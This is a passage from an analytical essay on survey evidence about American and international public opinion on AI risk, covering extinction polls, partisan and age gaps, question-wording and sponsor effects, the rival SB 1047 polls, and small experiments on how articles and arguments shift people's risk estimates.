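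If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI among their top two issues, then about 2% think extinction likely and rank AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction. The other 4 points of the 6% who named AI must come from the 73% who don't expect extinction, which makes about 5% of that group. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats it as a leading issue.

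People may call extinction likely without much thought, as a way of expressing general pessimism. Jain and his colleagues suggest another explanation, that a danger stays theoretical until it touches people's own lives. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The magazine found a similar sign in views on automation. Voters oppose a ban on it in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. If this explanation is right, the salience of AI could rise very fast after a crisis. The comparison with abortion is plausible, but it doesn't measure how opinion on AI would change.

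A voter may also believe AI is dangerous but see no way to vote on it. The truck driver in Minnesota said there was nothing he could do to control AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Someone who thinks the candidates would handle AI identically has little reason to name it as a top issue. It is therefore too strong to say that these voters don't care, because a top-two question measures priority, and someone with two more urgent worries can still care a great deal about AI.

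When people rate AI on its own, about 80% call human control highly important, but when AI has to compete with other issues, 6% put it near the top. Both figures can be accurate, but the difference matters when a campaign quotes a poll, because the second is a much better guide to what a politician will lose by ignoring AI.

### Party, age and use

For several years Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025 the two parties were equally worried, according to a Pew analysis that a blog reprinted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Most later polls find Democrats more worried, by margins that vary widely. The table includes a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May–1 June.

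| Date | Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Oct 2025 | Eom and colleagues | Very risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Mar 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned | 49% | 28% |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative effect on the country | 41% | 36% |
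| Sept 2026 | YouGov | Risks very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Sept 2026 | AP-NORC, in Boston 25 News | Developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

The size of the party gap depends partly on how strong a concern is counted. Quinnipiac's gap shrinks from 21 points to 11 when "somewhat concerned" answers are included, because half of all Republicans gave that answer. But YouGov and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question about speed, and the gap is 5 points in one survey and about 25 in the other. Republicans may have taken a cue from Donald Trump, who has cited China in arguing against slowing AI down. Zaller's model predicts such a split once party leaders take sides. The difference may instead come from sampling, since YouGov uses an opt-in panel and NORC a random one. The party gap in Annenberg's figures did not widen between the winter and the summer, so any real split must be very recent.

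Some answers about AI depend on which party holds the presidency. Pew found that in 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. In 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. AI is still less partisan than most subjects. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues, the parties' answers were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight, and 75 or 76 points apart on immigration, inflation and the economy.

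Young adults use AI more than older adults and generally expect worse from it. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who see more harm than good in AI rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The national figure was almost the same in both years, so older adults must have become less negative, by about 5 points if the young are a fifth of the adult population. But the age gap depends on the question. In the Quinnipiac poll, Generation Z was no more concerned about AI in general than baby boomers were, but 81% of Generation Z expected fewer jobs, against 66% of boomers. Navigator Research found younger people more favourable to AI than older people, which is compatible with worrying more about jobs.

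Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic about its overall effect. In the second Annenberg round, 29% of them expected a negative effect, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Use may reassure people, or worried people may avoid AI, and a single survey can't show which. The two groups differed less on more specific questions. Harm to employment was expected by 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users, while 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little.

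Non-users, the most negative group, had also heard the least about AI. Only 53% of them had heard at least a moderate amount, against 91% of heavy users. This is weak evidence against the industry's complaint that campaigners have frightened the public, since one would then expect the most negative group to have heard the most. It is weak because people can hear about AI without hearing from a campaign.

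### A choice experiment in seven countries

All of these polls are American, and the public's worry might be a product of American politics. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. It used commercial online panels with quotas for age, gender and education.

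Most people will say they want both safety and innovation if asked about each separately, so a conjoint experiment made them choose between packages of policies. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one proposal from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

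A computer combined the features of each proposal at random, so proposals for safety came from governments as often as proposals for innovation did. If people chose the safety proposals more often, it can only have been because of the safety aim. Across the seven countries, people chose them 12 percentage points more often than the innovation proposals, a preference about four times as large as that for governments over firms or for international over national rules.

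Since every pair has one winner, the average proposal wins 50% of the time, and a gap of 12 points means that safety proposals won about 56% and innovation proposals 44%. This understates the preference. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the choice could reveal nothing about it. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56,

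which gives *p* ≈ 0.6. When people had to choose between the two aims, about six choices in ten went to safety. That is a clear majority, but it is a long way from the 8 in 10 who favoured caution in the Fox News poll.

The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072, when researchers usually require less than 0.05). Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if people had no preference. So the study does not establish that the Chinese public prefers safety, let alone innovation. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation in general, and they preferred national rules written by governments.

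People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Left- and right-wing respondents did not differ, so American party politics is unlikely to explain the pattern. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked about workplaces, policing and weapons, not about extinction, and respondents could choose safety without giving up anything in return, such as lower prices or faster medical research. The online panels probably also under-represent poorer and rural people in countries such as India.

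### Understanding and causes

Almost no national poll tests whether people who call AI dangerous can explain why. Eom and colleagues came closest, by asking people about statements on the mistakes chatbots make. The public is fairly well informed about errors that people meet in daily life. About 74% knew that a chatbot's answer may be wrong even when it sounds definite, and 68% rejected the idea that an internet connection stops it from making things up. Just over half said they had seen a chatbot give a wrong answer that sounded real.

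The same survey's results are less encouraging on whether AI could escape human control. About 42% agreed that AI systems that generate text and images "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. The statement concerns present systems, so someone could accept it and still worry about later ones. But the result is in tension with the 8 in 10 who want AI kept under human control, and it suggests that many of them are thinking of something other than an uncontrollable machine.

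Self-rated knowledge is an even weaker guide. Of the people in the Quinnipiac poll who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned and 12% very excited. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, 31% were very concerned and 3% very excited. This resembles the older finding that people who know more about agricultural biotechnology hold stronger views in both directions. Lundgren and Tallberg instead used a short factual quiz, and people who answered every question correctly supported regulation more than the others did. Neither result fits the idea that better-informed citizens would worry less, but people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

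Surveys are also poor at identifying causes. Americans' concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, when millions of people first tried ChatGPT, the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction, and newspapers covered both extensively. Supporters of any of the competing claims can cite this rise as evidence. The flat years that followed are just as hard to interpret, because Pew's respondents did not report which advertisements, videos or news stories they had seen.

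## How far answers depend on wording and sponsor

If people have settled views on AI, they should give the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing. The cleanest test would be to give each version to a random half of one sample, but pollsters rarely do this for AI. Most comparisons are between separate polls, whose results may also differ because of the samples, events or chance.

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group close to the effective altruism movement, asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January, and 55% said yes. Polls with very similar wording can therefore differ by 15 points, so a gap of that size doesn't by itself show that wording matters.

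### The end of the human race

In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, published in October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned in 2025. When Rethink Priorities asked people in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

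One person could give all three answers without contradiction. Suppose a man thinks nuclear war has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and AI has a 5% chance. He might well call 5% a high risk, since everybody would die, and he has good reason to be concerned. But if he can name only one cause, he will name nuclear war.

Polls from a single month show how much answers depend on the question asked. The first figure below comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023).

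| Question about extinction from AI, April 2023 | Pollster | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you? | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| How likely is it, with no time limit? | YouGov | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| How likely is it within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | At least moderately likely | 22% |
| How likely is it within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities | At least moderately likely | 9% |
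| What is the most likely cause of extinction? | Rethink Priorities | AI | 4% |

Respondents saw more risk over 50 years than over 10, as one would expect from people who think about the question, because more can go wrong in the longer period. The concern item is harder to interpret because, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, "concerned" could describe how probable people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. When its researchers asked about worry in daily life, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

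The share also depends on which answers are counted. In September 2026 the research firm Public First polled 2,064 Americans for Politico on a graded scale. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A journalist could report 17%, 37% or 63% from these answers, and The Blaze's headline used the largest figure. The 37% is close to the ABC figure for "high risk". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% were concerned, but its scale had three levels of concern and only one answer for people with none. Excluding those who were "somewhat concerned" lowers the figure to 41%.

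Results also depend on how many answers people can pick. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% picked AI, four times Rethink's figure. Much of the apparent rise probably comes from the extra picks, since respondents averaged 2.08 picks each and AI received only about 8% of the total.

Other answers are much harder to reconcile. In Rethink's poll, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, reported by Android Central (2025), 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". If the same people had given both sets of answers, at least 28% of them (67 + 61 − 100) would have called two opposite predictions likely. The polls were two and a half years apart, but AI improved a great deal in that time, which should have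 made "never" less popular. Most people in the Yahoo poll also thought AI likely to destroy humanity, so some of them must have thought it likely both that AI would do this and that it would never surpass human intelligence. Both could happen, but campaigners who warn about superintelligence make a different argument.

A YouGov poll from March 2026 is another sign that people answer hastily. About 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, which is about the same as the figure for AI alone. It should be well above that figure, because "a technology" also includes nuclear weapons.

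Answers also change over time when the wording stays the same. The share of people concerned about extinction in YouGov's polls fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, before rising to 43%. General concern about AI in Pew's surveys hardly changed between August 2023 and June 2025. Views on extinction therefore seem less stable than views on AI as a whole, as Converse's work on non-attitudes would suggest.

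### Agreement bias and forced choice

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement, or to call a prediction likely, regardless of its content. It could explain why majorities expected both that AI will overtake human intelligence and that it never will. Pollsters can reduce this bias with a forced choice, in which people must pick one of two positions.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. On questions that asked respondents only to agree or disagree, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control. On questions that gave arguments on both sides or a choice between two approaches, support for oversight ranged from 55% to 78%. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions.

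Agreement bias is only one possible reason for the lower figures. AIPI didn't mention any drawback to the off switch, so respondents had little reason to object. To isolate the bias, AIPI would have had to show half the sample the reverse statement, that companies need not guarantee an off switch, and see how many agreed.

Support for a proposal in a forced choice can depend heavily on the alternative. In the survey, about 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. AIPI also asked about a similar but stricter law, a temporary ban on any system more powerful than today's until research shows that such systems would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over compulsory safety measures. The wording of the ban was almost identical both times, so agreement bias cannot explain the drop.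 Most people preferred the compulsory measures. Similarly, in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for a local ban on data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with AI rules instead of one without them.

All three figures are genuine, but a campaigner could quote the 82% or the 63% as support for a halt, and an industry group could quote the 21% as rejection of one. The 21% is the most informative figure if Congress is choosing between a ban and safety rules, and the 63% is the most informative if it is choosing between a ban and doing nothing.

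### Competition with China

When Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and moving fast against China, 8 in 10 preferred careful development. Hardly anybody favours carelessness, so the word "carefully" draws some people to that option, a weakness many such questions share. Reuters and Ipsos used similar language in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% thought it more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly", and 23% to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

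In the same week, most respondents to a CBS News and YouGov poll said the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they also wanted to slow development, and that very few wanted to stop it. Strictly speaking, these wishes are compatible, because both countries could slow down without changing which one is ahead.

But the United States could slow down and keep its lead only if China slowed down too or was far enough behind. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 36% of Americans thought China was already more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74% did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Many people therefore want both a slowdown and a lead but reject the assumptions that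 would make both possible. Pollsters could find out which they want more by asking them to choose on the assumption that China continues at full speed. The Reuters question is close to this, but respondents weren't told that safety would mean losing the lead.

The ranking is the same when people rate each goal separately as when they are forced to choose, which is some evidence that the word "safely" did not produce it. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought competing with China was highly important, compared with 8 in 10 for human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% considered it not too or not at all important.

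Staying ahead of rival countries gets more support when the alternative is something other than safety. When AIPI asked people to choose between two goals, 71% chose strategic advantage and keeping AI from America's enemies, while 17% chose developers' freedom to innovate. Americans seem to rank safety above staying ahead, and staying ahead above innovation for its own sake. An industry message about China would therefore probably appeal to more people than one about freedom for developers.

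America's New Majority Project tested a message about competition with China by asking one question twice in the same survey. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, still a minority, after respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The same people answered both times, so differences between samples can't explain the rise. However, they may have guessed what answer the pollster wanted, and they were not asked again later to see whether the change lasted.

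### Who pays for the poll

AIPI says it aims "to both gauge and shape public opinion", so its questions deserve a close reading. But its general results resemble those of pollsters with no stake in the issue. It found that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and Pew found the same of 52% of adults that month. AIPI asked this after a dozen questions about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which might easily have raised its figure.

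The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled development of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 after giving them short definitions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Extinction and human enfeeblement were among the most widely supported reasons against building it. In the ABC poll, by contrast, extinction was the risk that the fewest people called high, far behind hacking (73%) and job losses (65%). The results don't conflict, because the institute asked about reasons not to build superhuman AI, and people can think extinction unlikely but still consider it a strong reason not to build it.

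The institute's summary gives a less fair picture than its data by reporting that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. That 5% are the people who want expert-level or superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Many others may be content with the present pace, as 27% of adults were in the AP-NORC poll a year later.

RMG Research polled 1,000 registered voters in May 2026 for Leading the Future, a super PAC with close ties to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one, but does not give the question. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good.

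Pollsters without an industry client have differed by even more than this, so the sponsor need not explain the gap. In early 2023 Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 41% expected more harm than good. In April, Rethink, which had no obvious motive to make AI look popular, found that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile robots to mind, and Rethink offered more answer options between good and harm. Asking people about AI's effect on them personally can also produce an optimistic result. Even in the ABC poll, 50% called AI good for them personally and 49% bad. RMG may therefore have honestly reported the answers to a question that happened to favour optimism, but its figure can't establish that most Americans are optimistic about AI's effect on society.

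### The rival polls on SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, both cited polls of the state's voters. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned one in May, and that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted another just before the final votes in August. The wording of these two polls appears in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). A third poll is the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024).

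After critics complained about the AI Policy Institute's earlier polls, its director wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who is sceptical of AI regulation. The institute published the questionnaire and results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll, 2024 | What voters read about the bill | Case in favour | Case against | Support | Oppose |
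|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" | AI could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons | None | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | "Fear mongering", red tape, companies leaving the state | 59% | 20% |
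| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency, and fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for "small startup companies" | None | Investment and jobs would leave California | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and civil actions | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Power concentrated in a few companies, and harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

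Just before Rosenblatt's question about the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The Chamber said that the question used the bill's own language on penalties. But as The American Prospect points out, the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model then known, so small startups were in no danger of the fines. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the survey a manipulative "push poll" about a bill that nobody was proposing, and he was largely right.

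Another AIPI poll found 65% support in the same month, so Rosenblatt's wording seems to have lowered support by over 30 points. Experiments on political persuasion usually find effects of a few points. The effect was probably larger here because most voters knew nothing about SB 1047 except what the pollster had just told them. In AIPI's July poll, 38% weren't sure whether their legislators should vote for the bill. AIPI then asked whether it was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without an "unsure" option, and 60% said it was just right. Some of these people must have had no view of the bill.

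This supports a narrow form of the messaging claim. When a bill is unfamiliar, whoever writes the only description of it can largely determine how people answer. This helped the bill's supporters as well as its opponents. The 77% in May came from a question that included no objections, which made it as one-sided as Rosenblatt's, though much more accurate. In September the bill's co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, announced that 80% of voters nationwide wanted the governor to sign it (*New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047*, 2024). In AIPI's July poll of Californians, who had read arguments for and against the bill, 52% wanted him to sign it and 34% weren't sure.

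The poll written with Ball deserves the most trust, and it shows support shrinking as voters learned more about the dispute. After the first description, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. When given further arguments, voters sided with the supporters by 54% to 28%. In a version that named prominent people and organisations on each side, they did so by 48% to 33%. Between these last two questions, agreement with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats and barely changed among Republicans. The opponents named included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, both prominent Democrats, so Democratic voters may have taken a cue from them. The arguments also changed, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the names.

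### Findings that hold across wordings

Support for compulsory safety rules exceeds opposition in all of these polls except Rosenblatt's. This holds when respondents see arguments on both sides, when a critic helps write the question, and when the choice is between required and voluntary review (65% to 22% in AIPI's 2026 survey). No single percentage deserves much weight, but only a very unusual set of errors would produce so many majorities if the public were opposed or evenly divided.

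Most people also want AI to develop more slowly. In the Reuters poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Support for a complete halt is less firm. In 2023 YouGov tested three wordings of a question about pausing some AI research and found 58% to 61% support, with 60% for the version that included a short statement of opposition. Rethink used a more neutral wording and found 51%. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 48% wanted a pause and 31% did not. Polls usually find more support for a pause than for carrying on as before, but AIPI's forced-choice question suggests that most people would choose strict rules over a pause if they could.

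Polls on who should write AI rules conflict less than their sponsors implied. Rosenblatt found that Californians preferred federal policy to state policy by 51% to 25%. In the poll written with Ball, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only federal rules. In AIPI's 2026 survey, half of voters chose the option of letting states regulate until Congress passes a law, which reconciles the two earlier results.

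Results were fairly similar across the 2026 polls in which people rated the risk of human extinction from AI. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters called it likely; in the ABC poll, 33% of adults saw a high risk; and in the Politico poll, 37% saw at least a significant one. So roughly three in ten Americans will endorse the idea in a survey. The contradictory answers about whether AI will ever surpass human intelligence suggest that fewer have a worked-out reason for believing it.

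The AIPI and ABC polls found opposite age patterns. In AIPI's survey, the share of voters more concerned than excited about AI rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions differ, but they are similar enough that young people should not be the least concerned group in one poll and the most negative in the other.

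## Experiments with short explanations of AI risk

Pollsters who ask about extinction from AI seldom explain first why it might happen. But several researchers have given people a short article, video or paragraph about the danger and asked for their views immediately afterwards. Many of these researchers want the public to worry more about AI, and most of their studies were small.

### Before and after an article

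Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make extinction risk better known, ran one of the first such studies in December 2022. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each group of 50 read one news article or watched one video. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and afterwards. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

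Participants also ranked the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Georgiadis counted an article as raising a participant's awareness if AI moved up their ranking or appeared in it for the first time, which happened for 40% of participants. But she treated people who moved AI down as unaffected, so the measure would show a rise even if everyone had changed their answers at random. The 6.8-point rise in the average estimate is better evidence, because anyone who lowered their estimate pulled the average down.

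The study had no control group, though. People who answer the same question before and after reading an article about AI killing everyone can easily guess which way the researcher expects their answers to move. The sample was also unusual. One reader pointed out that 74% of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a second round in April 2023, which tested seven news items on 350 Americans. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the item. An article in *The Economist* raised awareness in 52% of its readers, and two Fox News items did so in about 30%. Over 80% of the *Economist* group trusted the magazine at least somewhat, while 55% to 62% of the Fox groups trusted the channel, so the researchers suggested that reputable outlets persuade more.

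Two of the items came from the same outlet, *Time* magazine. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-author of Soares's book, raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, while one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. Yudkowsky's article may have been more persuasive, but with only 50 readers each, the difference could also be chance.

Before reading anything, 12.3% of participants in the second round named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in December. The first sample was partly Dutch, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, ChatGPT had become famous in the meantime, and at least 80% of each group in the second round had heard of it.

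Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study with 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family. Each read one of four short texts and then said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. Across all four texts, 79% said they had become more concerned. Of the 25 people who read a text that introduced superintelligence through an analogy, 13 said they had become moderately or much more concerned, which is 52% with a margin of error of about 20 points.

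Wilson did not ask people how concerned they were before they read the text, and he had no control group, so his figures show only how people believed the text had changed them. We also can't tell from his results which text worked best, because differences as large as those he found would arise by chance about 18% of the time. One text said that people who know more about AI generally worry more about its catastrophic risks. That is doubtful, since the academic experts in a 2024 survey described earlier saw less risk in AI than the public did. Nobody checked whether readers questioned the claim.

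In a more careful study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms. To check that one sitting could change anybody's mind at all, they gave 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms, then analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

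After reading, these readers had a less favourable view of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, was about 147,000 for societal impact and 37 for safety testing. But the result was inconclusive for statements about humans losing control of AI, the outcome closest to the extinction argument. For readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers, the evidence favoured no change.

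Hou and colleagues measured views on loss of control and safety testing with different statements before and after the reading, so part of any change may come from the statements. Their result on societal impact is the soundest because they asked about it in the same words both times. But they tested only for change within the Doomsday group, although another 718 people, randomly assigned to read neutral texts about AI, could have served as a control group. Describing AI in human terms in those neutral texts made little or no difference to readers' views, which suggests that the content of an explanation matters more than its vocabulary.

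### A randomised comparison of fear and hope

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group, and the other three read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe if somebody misused it or it escaped control. One version covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope.

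The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. About 9% of its readers called extinction risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and its readers were only a third as likely as the control group to call it extremely low. If the groups were the same size, the 7-point difference in "extremely high" answers has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

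The articles ranked differently in their effects on support for policies. All three raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article raised it most, but its lead over the others was not statistically significant. Its readers found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work. The frightening article raised support most for a six-month pause in some AI development. These responses are reasonable, because someone can believe in a danger and still doubt that a particular law would reduce it.

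One reader objected that the study used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles might explain why their effects differed. Johanna also admitted testing too many things without firm hypotheses. But neither problem casts much doubt on the basic finding that people who had read about the danger rated it higher than people who hadn't.

### Good arguments, bad arguments and music

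AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans that bear on whether a good explanation persuades people more than a bad one, which the evidence above doesn't show. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

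Of the 500 people in the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points among those who read a real argument for AI risk. That is much less than the 6.8 points in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, perhaps because news articles and videos contain more explanation than a single argument. There were some signs in the Observatory's second round that longer items had more effect.

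In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling.

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce splits like these. It leaves out the people who didn't move and treats each of the others as a coin toss, because without any real effect a change should be as likely to go up as down. For 21 against 7, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

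*p* = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 7)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.01,

where C(28, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 28. In the main round, 20% and 15% of 500 are about 100 and 75 people, which gives *p* ≈ 0.07. The published percentages are rounded, so the true counts could be as far apart as 102 and 73 or as close as 98 and 77, and *p* could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.13.

The main round is therefore weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates at all. Even a much lower *p* would not show that people recognise good arguments, since a bad argument might have raised their estimates just as much.

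The drop in the first round is less likely to be due to chance, and chance would not easily explain the difference in the direction of change between the two rounds (*p* below 0.01). AI Impacts ran the rounds at different times and did not randomly assign people to them, but the counterarguments are the obvious explanation for the difference. This is good evidence that people take objections into account. Someone who thinks an argument is fairly good but the replies to it are better would also respond this way.

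The drop in participants' estimates doesn't show that they judged the objections well. People may lower their estimate whenever they see a list of objections, whatever it contains. One reader found it embarrassing, "as a human", that counterarguments reversed the result so easily, and suggested following each one with a reply. If each reply simply moved estimates back up, people would be responding to whichever side they had read last. A better test would show strong objections to a random half of participants and weak ones to the rest.

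These polls came closest to testing whether participants could tell good arguments from bad ones when they included an irrelevant one. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. They may have meant that AI probably would contribute to music, which is reasonable, but in that case the ratings don't measure how strong they found the case for AI risk.

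Changes in people's estimates distinguish the arguments better than their ratings do. By that measure, the music argument was the third worst at raising concern, and the arguments the researchers considered weakest also generally did poorly. So people's estimates may reflect the quality of an argument even when their ratings do not. But each argument had only about 45 readers. If 20% of them raised their estimate, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so the ranking could easily have been different.

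An appeal to expert opinion did worst, probably in large part because of its wording. It told people that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, and many participants had started with a higher figure. Someone who started at the median of 11% and trusted the experts would have had good reason to lower their estimate. Arguments about people misusing powerful tools or failing to control human institutions raised estimates most, ahead of those about AI as a new species or a rival agent. This suggests that the step from a capable machine to an uncontrollable one is a harder part of the case to convey.

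The results also depended on how people gave their answers. AI Impacts used a text box, a slider or a set of buttons with ranges such as 5–25%. People who used the buttons gave much lower estimates, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a small number seem acceptable. People who used the slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because they couldn't return it to exactly the same position.

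Some of the apparent changes of mind therefore came from imprecise answers. If everyone who lowered their estimate did so by accident, about as many people probably raised theirs by accident, which leaves only 5% of participants who were persuaded. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, and added a comment that explained neither answer.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

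Some critics think publicising the extinction argument is harmful, even if people can follow it. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for an end to talk of a future "AI doomsday" while AI causes problems today. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. They fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

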